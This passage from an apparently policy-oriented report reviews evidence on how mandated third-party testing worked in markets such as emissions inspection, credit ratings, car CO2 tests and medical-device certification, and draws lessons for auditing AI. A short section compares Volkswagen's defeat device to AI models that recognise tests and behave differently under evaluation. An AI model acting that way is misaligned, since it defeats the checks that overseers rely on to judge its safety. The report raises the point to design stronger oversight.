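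By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. In advertising, however, sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was 6% higher than before the GDPR. Sites may have learned that they could relax, because regulators had criticised advertising most but issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to separate these explanations, because the GDPR also covers foreign sites that serve Europeans. They therefore put more weight on the sudden drop, three-quarters of which happened within two days of the deadline.

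The sites that cut the most vendors had a small share of EU visitors. This may be because the fines are based on global revenue. A site that earns 5% of its revenue in the EU could be fined 4% of its total revenue, which is four-fifths of what it earns there. An AI law with similar fines could have its strongest effect on developers with only a few customers in the country that passed it.

Later reviews are more cautious about the lasting effect. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) concludes that large firms gained market share and small ones found it harder to compete, but it relies partly on the 17% figure, and that effect had faded within months. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) reports that sites embedded fewer trackers after the GDPR but that the tracking industry's overall structure stayed largely the same. It says only that the regulation "may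 have inadvertently increased" concentration.

The losses among mobile apps look much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and find that entry of new apps fell by half. In their economic model, the regulation eventually reduces users' benefit from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

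NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the 47% fall in new apps overall. The rule would have done little harm if it had removed only worthless apps. The similar declines make sense if developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, because a higher cost of entry then deters future hits along with future failures.

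These are mainly comparisons of the same store before and after the rule, so other changes at the time could account for part of the fall. For example, the data would look similar if Google had removed poor apps in 2018. MediaPost's *GDPR Has A Chilling Effect On App Development, Paper States* quotes the study's counts, in which the number of apps peaked at 2.8 million in the last quarter of 2017, before enforcement began, and fell by about 32% by the end of 2018. Developers may have left early to avoid the rule, but the timing doesn't prove it.

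It is also unclear how much privacy users gained in return. The NBER summary describes the remaining apps as less intrusive, but *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on how widely apps in the UK Play Store used third-party trackers.

The GDPR created business for firms that sell compliance tools. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) tracked 11,819 websites in countries under the regulation and counted the suppliers of tools for requesting users' consent, finding fewer than 20 before the GDPR and 35 by the end of 2019. The early leader, Iubenda, had supplied more than 40% of the sites that used such a tool, but it quickly lost market share to newcomers. The GDPR therefore seems to have helped the largest firms in one market while opening another to new firms.

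More suppliers did not necessarily mean better compliance. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that most sites that asked for consent made acceptance the default, and that sites loaded tracking cookies before users had answered. The suppliers were selling software to the regulated firms, so their growth is weak evidence of whether a mandate would produce independent assessors.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants

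A government can also require firms to publish their quality without setting a higher minimum. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county responded within weeks by requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grade in the window, effective January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results.

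Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined restaurants' inspection results with their revenue from tax records. Hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before the cards were introduced, but afterwards an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Some cities in the county left display voluntary for a while, and restaurants there improved almost as much, perhaps because they expected it to become compulsory.

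Scores could have risen because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records and found that admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. Later researchers found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

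*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) concluded that the illness result does not hold up. The original study used hospital data for 1995 to 1999. Data for 1983 to 2009 show that one of California's largest salmonella outbreaks hit the south of the state a few years before grading began. Los Angeles admissions peaked in 1994 and were already falling when the grades were introduced. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other southern counties, they found the same "effect" of grading, although none of those counties had changed their grading policy.

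They also found that Jin and Leslie, who had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, wrongly assumed that those illnesses and food-related ones followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. The effect disappeared when the model allowed for different trends and used the rest of southern California as the comparison.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) showed that illness in Los Angeles still fell clearly relative to central and northern California, though not relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but the outbreak is a better explanation because it accounts for a decline that began before any restaurant had a grade card. Grades may still have improved health. Ho and colleagues explained in an earlier abstract that a few outbreaks cause most of these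 hospital admissions, and that better-designed tests would miss even a substantial effect.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, and later evidence also shows that customers respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning cut them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive a second. But diners are protecting their own health, so published AI test results might have less influence when the risk falls on people other than the buyer.

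### Small firms, and the disagreement about safety

In all three cases with evidence on entry, stricter rules hurt small and new firms, though apparently for different reasons. In child care, where the typical centre had fewer than a dozen employees, the rules raised running costs. Device makers needed money and experience to get through FDA review. Small web vendors lost customers partly because websites preferred to keep the large vendors. Exempting small AI developers could remove the first two problems but might worsen the third, because cautious buyers would notice that the exempt products had not passed a test.

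Restaurant grades probably put less pressure on small firms, since the county was already inspecting restaurants. The number of restaurants subject to inspection rose from 19,590 to 22,652 between 1996 and 1998, so there was no mass closure, but Jin and Leslie did not study which restaurants closed.

The cases conflict on safety. Stricter staffing ratios seem to have improved child care, while dropping premarket review seems to have left some old medical devices no less safe and may have made others safer. The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Accreditation and hygiene scores describe how a business operates. The device and restaurant studies also counted injuries and illnesses, which matter more, but critics have challenged those results.

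Some of the conflict is probably real, because a rule's effect depends on what would discipline firms without it. Many parents can't judge the quality of a centre, so a staffing rule added discipline that parents couldn't provide, whereas large device makers already had reason to fear lawsuits. Choosing between premarket tests and lawsuits to regulate small firms is difficult, because the tests exclude them most and lawsuits deter them least. Rogers suggests requiring small device makers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their safety. Insurers of small AI developers would have much less experience of past failures to base prices on.

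## Records of cheating on tests and of lenient assessors

### Emissions tests in New York

A firm that stays in business after a rule tightens may have become safer, or it may have found a way to pass the test without becoming safer. Vehicle inspections are good for telling these cases apart, because private garages carry out the tests and report millions of results to the government.

New York State fixes the price of an emissions test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, and drivers want a pass above all. Most garages also do repairs, which are worth far more to them than the test fee. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year, about half of which is typically gross margin. Drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

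Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so this is about one in 80 of the failing cars. The first competitor had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising with each competitor up to the sixth. Over the four years, competition produced an estimated 39,000 extra passes. Bennett and colleagues estimated that these added about as much pollution as a million average cars, but this assumes that each wrongly passed car was among the dirtiest 1% on the road.

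Because cars in crowded areas might have been cleaner, the researchers compared cars of the same make and model, and adjusted for age, mileage, neighbourhood and year of inspection. They could not see how well owners had maintained their cars, so they also looked for patterns that only leniency would explain.

The first check used 442 garages that belong to city agencies, universities and utilities. They test only their owners' vehicles, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points with each additional neighbour. If something about crowded areas made cars cleaner, their pass rates should have risen instead.

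The second check relied on the fact that mechanics can erase the fault codes that the test reads from a car's computer. They can do this with a tool or by disconnecting the battery, but several indicators then show "not ready" until someone has driven the car for a while. New York accepts two such indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. When engineers at the University of California, Riverside, erased the codes of failing cars, half could pass with two indicators allowed and a quarter with one. In New York, each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Newer cars also fail less often, which could explain a smaller effect but probably not one near zero.

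Competition also had no clear effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

With no competitor nearby, garages in their first year were stricter than established ones, with a pass rate nearly one percentage point lower. But each nearby competitor raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for an established garage. On these figures, new garages were more lenient than established ones only if they had five or more competitors nearby, and the average garage had fewer than two. New garages were also under great pressure, since about three-quarters stopped testing within two years. If an AI mandate created many new assessors at once, most would be in a similar position.

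Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. They also inferred the leniency from pass rates rather than observing it directly. More direct evidence comes from a covert audit in Salt Lake City, which found that nearly 10% of garages openly tested one car in place of another. New York's own enforcement exposed few offenders. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

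Studies of other countries report similar behavior. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* examines 22.5 million roadworthiness tests in Sweden from 2010 to 2015 and finds that stations in highly competitive areas were more lenient, even though Sweden had designed its market to discourage this. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* finds that inspectors in Chile began to misreport as soon as they had a competitor. They did so even though they can lose their concession for misreporting, and even though two inspectors who share a fixed pool of drivers gain nothing overall if both are lenient.

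### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

Bond ratings are closer to AI evaluation than car inspections are, because the assessor has to judge the risk of a rare future failure. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated American ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch's growth varied by industry, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this variation to study how the older agencies responded.

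Ratings rose where Fitch gained more market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step rise, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. After adjustment for companies' finances and fixed differences between companies, the figure was one in nine, with weaker statistical support. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

The ratings also became less informative. In one version of the analysis, companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with an investment-grade rating in industries where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. Companies' accounts predicted default as well as before in those industries, so default had not simply become harder to predict.

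Rating shopping is an unlikely cause. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn think competition instead reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting, which can also happen in Bolton and colleagues' model.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute Becker and Milbourn's result, finding no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry-level influences. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for fixed differences between industries, so the disagreement is presumably about influences that changed over time. For example, if an industry's prospects improved in ways that accounts don't capture, its ratings might rise while Fitch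 happened to be winning business there. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or borrowing, which counts against that possibility. Even so, the ratings evidence is less secure than the evidence on car inspections.

Competition sometimes improves quality. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which the arrival of a second rating agency made insurers' ratings more informative, and a study in which competition improved the work of equity analysts, who forecast companies' results. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and a forecast for the next few months is soon proved right or wrong. Proving a bond rating wrong can take ten years or more, and the same could be true of a certificate that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

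### Cleaner in the laboratory than on the road

Carmakers beat the EU's carbon dioxide test without needing a lenient assessor. In 2007 the EU announced that each maker's new cars could emit an average of at most 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for weight. The limit, which was meant to cut emissions by 18%, became fully binding in 2015. A maker whose fleet stayed at the 2007 average would have owed a penalty of about €1,280 per car, when the average car price was €22,250.

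Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found that cars' official emissions, which were measured in a laboratory test, fell by 14% between 2007 and 2011. Cars did not become smaller or less powerful, so engineers seemed to have made them more efficient. Reynaert checked the official figures against the fuel that cars used on the road, using data from 12,000 drivers, 22 million visits to fuel stations and the drivers' odometer readings.

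After the emissions standard was announced, cars' official efficiency improved about 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, but their efficiency on the road improved only about 0.7 points a year faster. Reynaert concludes that about 30% of the extra progress was real and 70% was gaming, by which he means lowering the official rating without lowering emissions on the road. Carmakers prepared a single "golden vehicle" for the test, with tape, low-resistance tyres and software that ran the engine in a special programme. In his simulation of the market, the standard cut actual emissions by 5%.

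Tying the limit to weight also weakened the policy. A fleet averaging 1,650 kilograms, typical of an SUV, could emit about 143 grams per kilometre, while one averaging 1,250 kilograms, typical of a compact car, could emit only about 124 grams. The German government lobbied for a weight-based limit, which suited its makers of heavy cars, while France and Italy wanted a uniform one. In the simulation, a uniform limit would have cut actual emissions by 11%, because carmakers would have changed their prices to sell more low-emission cars.

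Car buyers had little reason to object when carmakers gamed fuel-use ratings. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, calculate that buyers usually gained from the gaming, even if it fooled them. Carmakers passed on some of their savings, and the lower prices were worth more to buyers than accurate ratings. The losses fell on people affected by the emissions. The same could happen if an AI developer avoided expensive safety work and charged its customers less.

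In a summary of this work, Reynaert and Sallee estimate that an emission standard roughly triples what a single firm can gain by cheating while its competitors are honest. A flattering rating helps to sell cars even without a standard, but under a standard it also saves the firm the compliance costs that its honest competitors pay.

### Volkswagen's test-recognition software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. The official test ran the car on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds, and the software checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If the readings matched the test, the car ran its full emission controls. On the road, it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs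 and help to form smog. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars would have passed every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road results by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. For more than a year, Volkswagen answered regulators' questions by blaming technical problems. It admitted to using cheating software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

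EU law also banned defeat devices but left enforcement to national authorities. According to *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later European Parliament inquiry found that member states had failed in their duty to monitor the ban and had applied its exemptions inconsistently. Alé-Chilet and colleagues suggest that governments may have been reluctant to damage an industry as important as carmaking, which employs 11% of manufacturing workers in Germany.

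AI models that recognise tests raise the same problem. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, though, so an investigator could find the code and show what it was for. That would be much harder with behaviour that a model had learned in training.

### An agreement on small tanks

Competition between carmakers might have limited the cheating, since a maker of clean cars could have exposed a rival whose cars were dirty. The German carmakers BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen removed some of that pressure by agreeing among themselves. Their engineers had met regularly since the 1990s to discuss technology, and from 2006 they also discussed how to meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. The EU's new standard, Euro 6, lowered the limit in 2014 from 0.18 to 0.08 grams per kilometre.

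Large diesel cars could meet the limit by spraying a urea fluid into the exhaust, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A bigger tank for the fluid costs more and takes up luggage space, so the three companies agreed to limit the size of the tanks. They also wanted a tank to last a year, so that a mechanic could refill it at the annual service. A small tank that has to last a year can release only a little fluid per kilometre.

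Across the industry, the fluid tanks on diesel cars held about 16 litres on average, roughly 13 litres less than Alé-Chilet and colleagues calculate the cars needed. They estimate that the missing capacity would have cost about €550 per car and taken up luggage space that buyers valued at €231. In a set of road tests, almost three-quarters of the models exceeded the emissions limit, and average emissions were three times the limit. Other carmakers' tanks were also too small, but the three companies' cars used about 8% less fluid per litre of fuel than theirs.

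A carmaker that skimps on emission controls gains customers from those that don't, so each would normally prefer its competitors to install big, expensive tanks. Alé-Chilet and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agreement to comply less is profitable only if a company expects a smaller penalty when its competitors cheat too. They suggest several reasons why the expected penalty might be smaller. The public may blame each company less when several are guilty. A competitor that is also cheating is less likely to report the others. A regulator that compares tanks across companies will notice nothing odd, and may hesitate to punish a whole industry.

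They estimate that acting together reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69–345 million. The extra pollution left society €1.57–5.57 billion worse off, after counting the gains to carmakers and buyers. The range is wide partly because nobody knows what the companies would have done separately. In one version of the analysis, the whole industry would have met the limit without the agreement. In another, all the carmakers would still have missed it, but the three companies would have missed it by less.

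The European Commission punished the agreement in July 2021 under competition law. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports fines of €875 million for BMW and Volkswagen. Daimler avoided a fine of €727 million because it was the first to report the cartel. The Commission accused the companies of agreeing not to clean emissions beyond the legal requirement. This implies that they met the requirement, but Alé-Chilet and colleagues point out that the road tests contradict this. They think the Commission avoided the question because only member states can rule on whether a car meets emission limits. They found no evidence that the companies explicitly agreed to break the limit or use defeat devices, although according to an internal report from 2011, Euro 6 would require 50% more fluid.

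AI developers have good reasons to share safety methods, but the carmakers' meetings also began as ordinary cooperation between engineers. A competition authority could therefore let AI developers exchange safety methods but forbid them to agree on how little testing or protection is enough.

### The breast implants that nobody tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and examined its design file, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel. PIP filled many implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. French regulators discovered this in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. In 2013 a French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud and sentenced him to four years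 in prison.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, so PIP had time to hide the unapproved gel. The certifier did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have discovered that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

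The EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, in February 2017. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its obligations. The court left damages to national law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. French courts disagreed, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case that other patients had brought.

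The certifier could therefore do most of what the law required without examining the gel inside an implant. The EU's current rules for medical devices require an unannounced audit, with tests on samples, at least once every five years. A similar interval would be far too long for AI. An AI developer could also deceive an auditor as PIP did, by providing accurate documents about one version of a model and selling access to another.

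### What made cheating harder

Predictability mattered in nearly all these cases. PIP knew when the auditors were coming, carmakers knew the exact driving cycle, and New York mechanics knew how many indicators could be "not ready". Public benchmarks give AI developers a similar chance to prepare. Changing the test seems to help, since competition had almost no effect on New York's pass rates for cars that faced the stricter indicator rule.

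In 2017, the EU began replacing its driving cycle and added road tests. The three German carmakers then increased their fluid from about 1.6% to 1.8% of the fuel used, and their cars' average emissions fell from 2.8 times the limit to about 1.5 times. Evidently, they could have fitted better tanks earlier. However, the change followed the Volkswagen scandal, so the carmakers may also have been responding to public anger and closer attention from regulators.

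In several cases, the assessor had a financial reason to be lenient. PIP's certifier depended on fees from PIP, and New York's garages wanted repair work. But Volkswagen deceived an American government agency that had no contract to lose. Paying AI assessors from an independent fund, as the Gujarat trial did with pollution auditors, would therefore not fix a test that an AI system can recognise.

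Chile's experience with vehicle inspections suggests another solution when the assessor's income is the problem. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* finds that giving each local market to a single inspector lowers approval rates without making the service worse. Inspectors still compete for the concession, but no longer for individual drivers. A government could similarly hold a tender for the right to audit AI developers in one sector, though the winner would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

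Users could also pay for the assessment, which would remove the assessor's reason to please the developer. Rating agencies once charged subscribers, but in the early 1970s they switched to charging bond issuers. Becker and Milbourn cite the observation that the agencies switched because the spread of cheap photocopying had made it easy for subscribers to pass ratings on. AI test results are even easier to copy, so an evaluator that relied on subscriptions would probably need customers who wanted private tests of how they use AI.

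Official rechecks did little to expose the largest frauds. The evidence came instead from portable equipment on the road, fuel receipts and surgeons' reports of ruptured implants. All of these sources showed how the product performed in ordinary use, where the firm could not prepare it for a test. For AI, the closest equivalents are incident reports and samples of real conversations. Developers hold most of the conversations, so a regulator would need legal access to them.

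### Cheating compared with having no rule

None of these cases shows how much harm there would have been without a mandate. Even a badly gamed rule can do some good. In Reynaert's simulation, the EU's carbon dioxide standard cut actual emissions by 5% compared with no standard. The costs to carmakers and buyers exceeded the value of that cut. The net benefit became slightly positive only when he included side benefits, such as less local pollution, and fuel savings that buyers had undervalued. Reynaert writes in a summary of the work that better enforcement would have raised the costs further but made the policy worthwhile, because emissions would have fallen much more.

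The diesel limit probably achieved something too. Carmakers installed exhaust treatment systems costing about €687 per car, which they would have had little reason to do without the rule. In the road tests that Alé-Chilet and colleagues analysed, each extra litre of tank capacity was associated with about 8 milligrams less nitrogen oxides per kilometre. If this also holds for very small tanks, an undersized 16-litre tank removed roughly 0.13 grams per kilometre. The cars still emitted about 0.24 grams per kilometre on average, above even the previous limit of 0.18. This does not show that the new standard failed, because older cars may have exceeded their own limit by just as much.

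In New York, 7% of cars failed despite the leniency, and many of them presumably got repairs that their owners would otherwise have put off. Estimating that benefit would require comparing New York with similar places that had no inspections. The effect of certification in the PIP case is even harder to judge. Without the requirement, other companies might also have used industrial silicone, but surgeons might have been more suspicious of a cheap implant without a certificate.

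## Counts of testing capacity after a mandate

The EU's Medical Device Regulation provides the fullest record of how the number of assessors changes after a mandate, because officials have counted applications and certificates since 2021. The record shows a shortage of assessors that lasted years, followed by layoffs. Three American mandates with different designs help explain why.

### Starting again with Europe's device certifiers

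EU law has required notified bodies to certify riskier medical devices since the 1990s. A regulation adopted in 2017 kept this system but made every notified body apply for designation again, partly because of safety problems with PIP breast implants. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) also mentions problems with metal hip joints and surgical meshes. Under the old rules, notified bodies differed in how thoroughly they examined clinical evidence and whether they used unannounced inspections, and national authorities supervised them differently.

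Each certifier that applies for designation now faces an assessment by its national authority and a joint team of experts from the Commission and other countries, and must correct any failings they find. Most failings have concerned procedures and staffing. Designation has taken 1,041 days on average, or nearly three years, although the most recent successful applicant needed only 745. The two slowest steps were the check on the applicant's corrections and the national authority's final decision.

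The regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. The table's counts of certifiers come from the *Medical Device Survey 2025* by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. Its running totals come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys all notified bodies for the Commission.

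| Date | Notified bodies at end of previous year | Applications so far | Certificates so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 18 | 1,840 | 224 |
| April 2022 | 25 | 6,188 | 1,069 |
| March 2023 | 36 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 42 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 50 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The number of certifiers nearly tripled in five years, mostly because existing certifiers regained permission to operate. Of the 51 that held a designation in October 2025, 45 had already certified devices under the old rules.

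The total also overstates how much choice a manufacturer has. At the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules for devices and laboratory tests, while half had issued 68 or fewer. Relatively few certifiers are approved for the most complex products, such as implants with their own power source.

The certificate totals are also hard to interpret, since only about half of the certificates issued by February 2026 were first-time ones. The Commission described the 10,554 certificates issued by October 2024 as comparable to the number under the old rules, although it put that number at 25,034. One certificate can cover many products, so neither figure shows how many devices had made the transition.

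### From shortage to layoffs

Manufacturers originally had until May 2024 to replace their old certificates. As of March 2023, certifiers working at the previous year's pace would have needed more than ten years to replace all 25,034. Not every old certificate needed a replacement, but the EU feared that hospitals would run out of important devices, so it extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for medium-risk ones. It also twice extended the deadlines for laboratory tests, which a separate regulation covers.

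Manufacturers were also partly to blame. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would reform the system, cites their poor preparation among the causes. Even in February 2026, only 14 of 52 certifiers said that most of the submissions they received were complete.

To benefit from the extension, manufacturers had to apply to a certifier by May 2024 and sign a contract by that September. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two of the institute's surveys. Certifiers received about 8,100 applications in the year to February 2025 but about 4,400 in the following year. A few certifiers changed how they counted applications, which accounts for some of the fall.

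Team-NB's members cut staff in 2025, for the first time in over ten years. The number of employees assessing devices fell 8%, to 3,358 full-time equivalents, and the number of outside contractors fell 21%, to 741. Team-NB (2026) says its members had to lay people off to keep operating.

Team-NB also reports slower growth in certificates, with its members issuing about 4,300 device certificates in 2025, compared with 4,800 in 2024. The official totals are less clear. They rose by about 5,800 in the year to February 2026, more than the 5,200 of the year before, but by only 503 in the last four months. Changes in counting affected the four-month figure too. The fall in applications is better evidence that work was declining, since certificates issued in 2025 mostly reflect applications from earlier years.

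The extension probably contributed to the fall in work, because a manufacturer that had applied and signed a contract could keep selling its old product for years and put off the expensive part of the process. But some lull was likely after such a rush, and manufacturers had also dropped products they would otherwise have had to certify. By late 2025 the Commission was preparing to relax the rules, which gave manufacturers another reason to wait.

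Much of the postponed work remains. By October 2025, 38% of the 152 device manufacturers in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey had certified no more than a tenth of the products they planned to keep, while 35% had certified more than nine-tenths. If the slower manufacturers all rush to meet the 2027 and 2028 deadlines, a smaller workforce will have to handle the work. The extension would then have delayed the shortage and made it harder to solve.

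### Delays, fees and withdrawn products

In February 2026, about half of certifiers said that a new certificate covering both a product and its maker's quality system (its procedures for design and production) took 13 to 18 months on average, and another 41% said it took longer. In October 2025, 54% of manufacturers put the average at more than 18 months, compared with 36% of certifiers. Manufacturers with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey. The Commission attributes the time almost equally to manufacturers and certifiers.

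Lack of staff no longer seems to be the main obstacle to getting an application accepted. Certifiers cited it in 30 of the 524 refusals they explained, far less often than they cited incomplete paperwork or applications outside their remit.

The evidence on price is clearer for certifiers' fees than for total costs. The average fee for a manufacturer's first quality-system certificate was about €43,000 in the Commission's evaluation and €57,000 in the institute's later survey of manufacturers. For a product certificate, the figures were €76,000 and €84,000. Annual maintenance fees add tens of thousands of euros. In the Commission's figures, fees for the most recent quality-system certificates were 13% higher than for the first ones, but fees for product certificates were 10% lower. A severe and lasting shortage would normally raise both, though neither source compares these fees with those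 under the old rules.

Estimates of total cost, including staff time and clinical data, vary too widely to be very useful. The average for a first quality-system certificate is €642,000 in the Commission's evaluation and €89,000 in the later survey. Each average comes from a few dozen manufacturers, and the later survey excluded answers above €1 million.

Such costs can make it unprofitable to keep selling a product. In the institute's survey, 73 of the 152 device manufacturers had stopped supplying some products to the EU since 2021. Of these, 46 said that the revenue did not justify the cost of reapproval, 37 mentioned low sales, and only one mentioned a recall or safety concern. According to RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, another study found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product range.

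These surveys can't show how many withdrawals the regulation caused. Firms also gave ordinary commercial reasons, such as replacing an old product with a new one. The institute doesn't know how many manufacturers saw its survey, so those with complaints may be overrepresented. No one counted how many devices were on sale before the regulation. Still, manufacturers rarely described the products they withdrew as unsafe, so the losses probably include useful devices with few buyers.

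### What the Commission wants to change

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to make certification cheaper, with estimated savings of more than €3 billion a year. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Certifiers would examine fewer files on low- and medium-risk devices and could inspect factories remotely or, in some cases, visit every two years instead of annually. Experts from the Commission and other countries would help monitor designated certifiers at least every two years.

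The proposal would also allow unannounced audits only when there is a specific reason for one. In the PIP case, no outsider had such a reason until surgeons reported ruptures. Routine surprise visits are expensive, but they are one of the few checks that don't require someone to have already noticed a problem.

Micro and small manufacturers would receive discounts on certifiers' fees. In Team-NB's survey, they make up about two-thirds of the device manufacturers its members serve. Team-NB warns of unintended consequences and has an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports the warning. If two-thirds of customers paid 50% less and fees were otherwise equal, certifiers would lose a third of their fee income unless they doubled the fees of other customers. Governments could pay for the discount instead. In its response to the proposal, Team-NB (2026) recommends rewarding manufacturers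 for good compliance and concentrating oversight early in a product's life, when most problems arise.

Fewer checks would reduce the risk of a second shortage, but would also leave less work for certifiers that spent years and a lot of money meeting the stricter designation rules. A firm deciding whether to enter a new testing market has to allow for the chance that the government will later shrink it.

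### Electrical laboratories in the United States

American workplace rules have long required outside approval of many kinds of electrical equipment. Until the late 1980s, the rules named only two organisations that could give it, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual. A smaller competitor, MET Laboratories, sued, and in 1988 OSHA replaced the two names with a programme that recognises any laboratory that can show it is competent and independent of manufacturers and employers.

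MET gained recognition in 1989, and the programme now has about 20 laboratories. OSHA avoided a shortage when it opened the field by giving the two incumbents temporary recognition for five years while newcomers applied. The newcomers could also use published safety standards, many of which Underwriters Laboratories itself had written, instead of inventing their own tests.

Because demand for testing already existed, this case is about who may supply it, not whether a mandate creates demand. It shows that a government can end a legal duopoly without interrupting the service. The number of laboratories isn't enough to determine how much business the incumbents lost or whether fees fell.

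### Children's products after 2008

In 2007 American companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint. Congress responded in August 2008 by requiring independent tests of children's products. The first testing requirement, for lead in paint, applied to products made after 21 December 2008, four months after the law passed.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission managed this by relying on work others had already done. It accepts laboratories accredited under the international standard for testing laboratories by a body that belongs to a global recognition agreement. Large testing companies had been checking toys for retailers for years, and chemists knew how to measure lead. The commission's list has since grown to several hundred laboratories, many of them in China, where factories make most of the toys.

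Even so, the timetable was too ambitious for many of the other tests. In early 2009 the commission suspended enforcement for a range of products and substances, in some cases until the end of 2011. During that time it wrote the detailed rules and let manufacturers rely on component tests, so a toymaker could use its paint supplier's results instead of testing every painted toy.

The number of laboratories did little to help the smallest manufacturers, because a test costs the same however many toys they sell. Craft makers campaigned against the law, and in 2011 Congress eased the testing rules for businesses with revenue of up to $1 million, for products they make no more than 7,500 of a year. These businesses must still meet the safety limits and get outside tests for some of the worst hazards, including lead paint and unsafe cribs.

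### Cybersecurity in the defence supply chain

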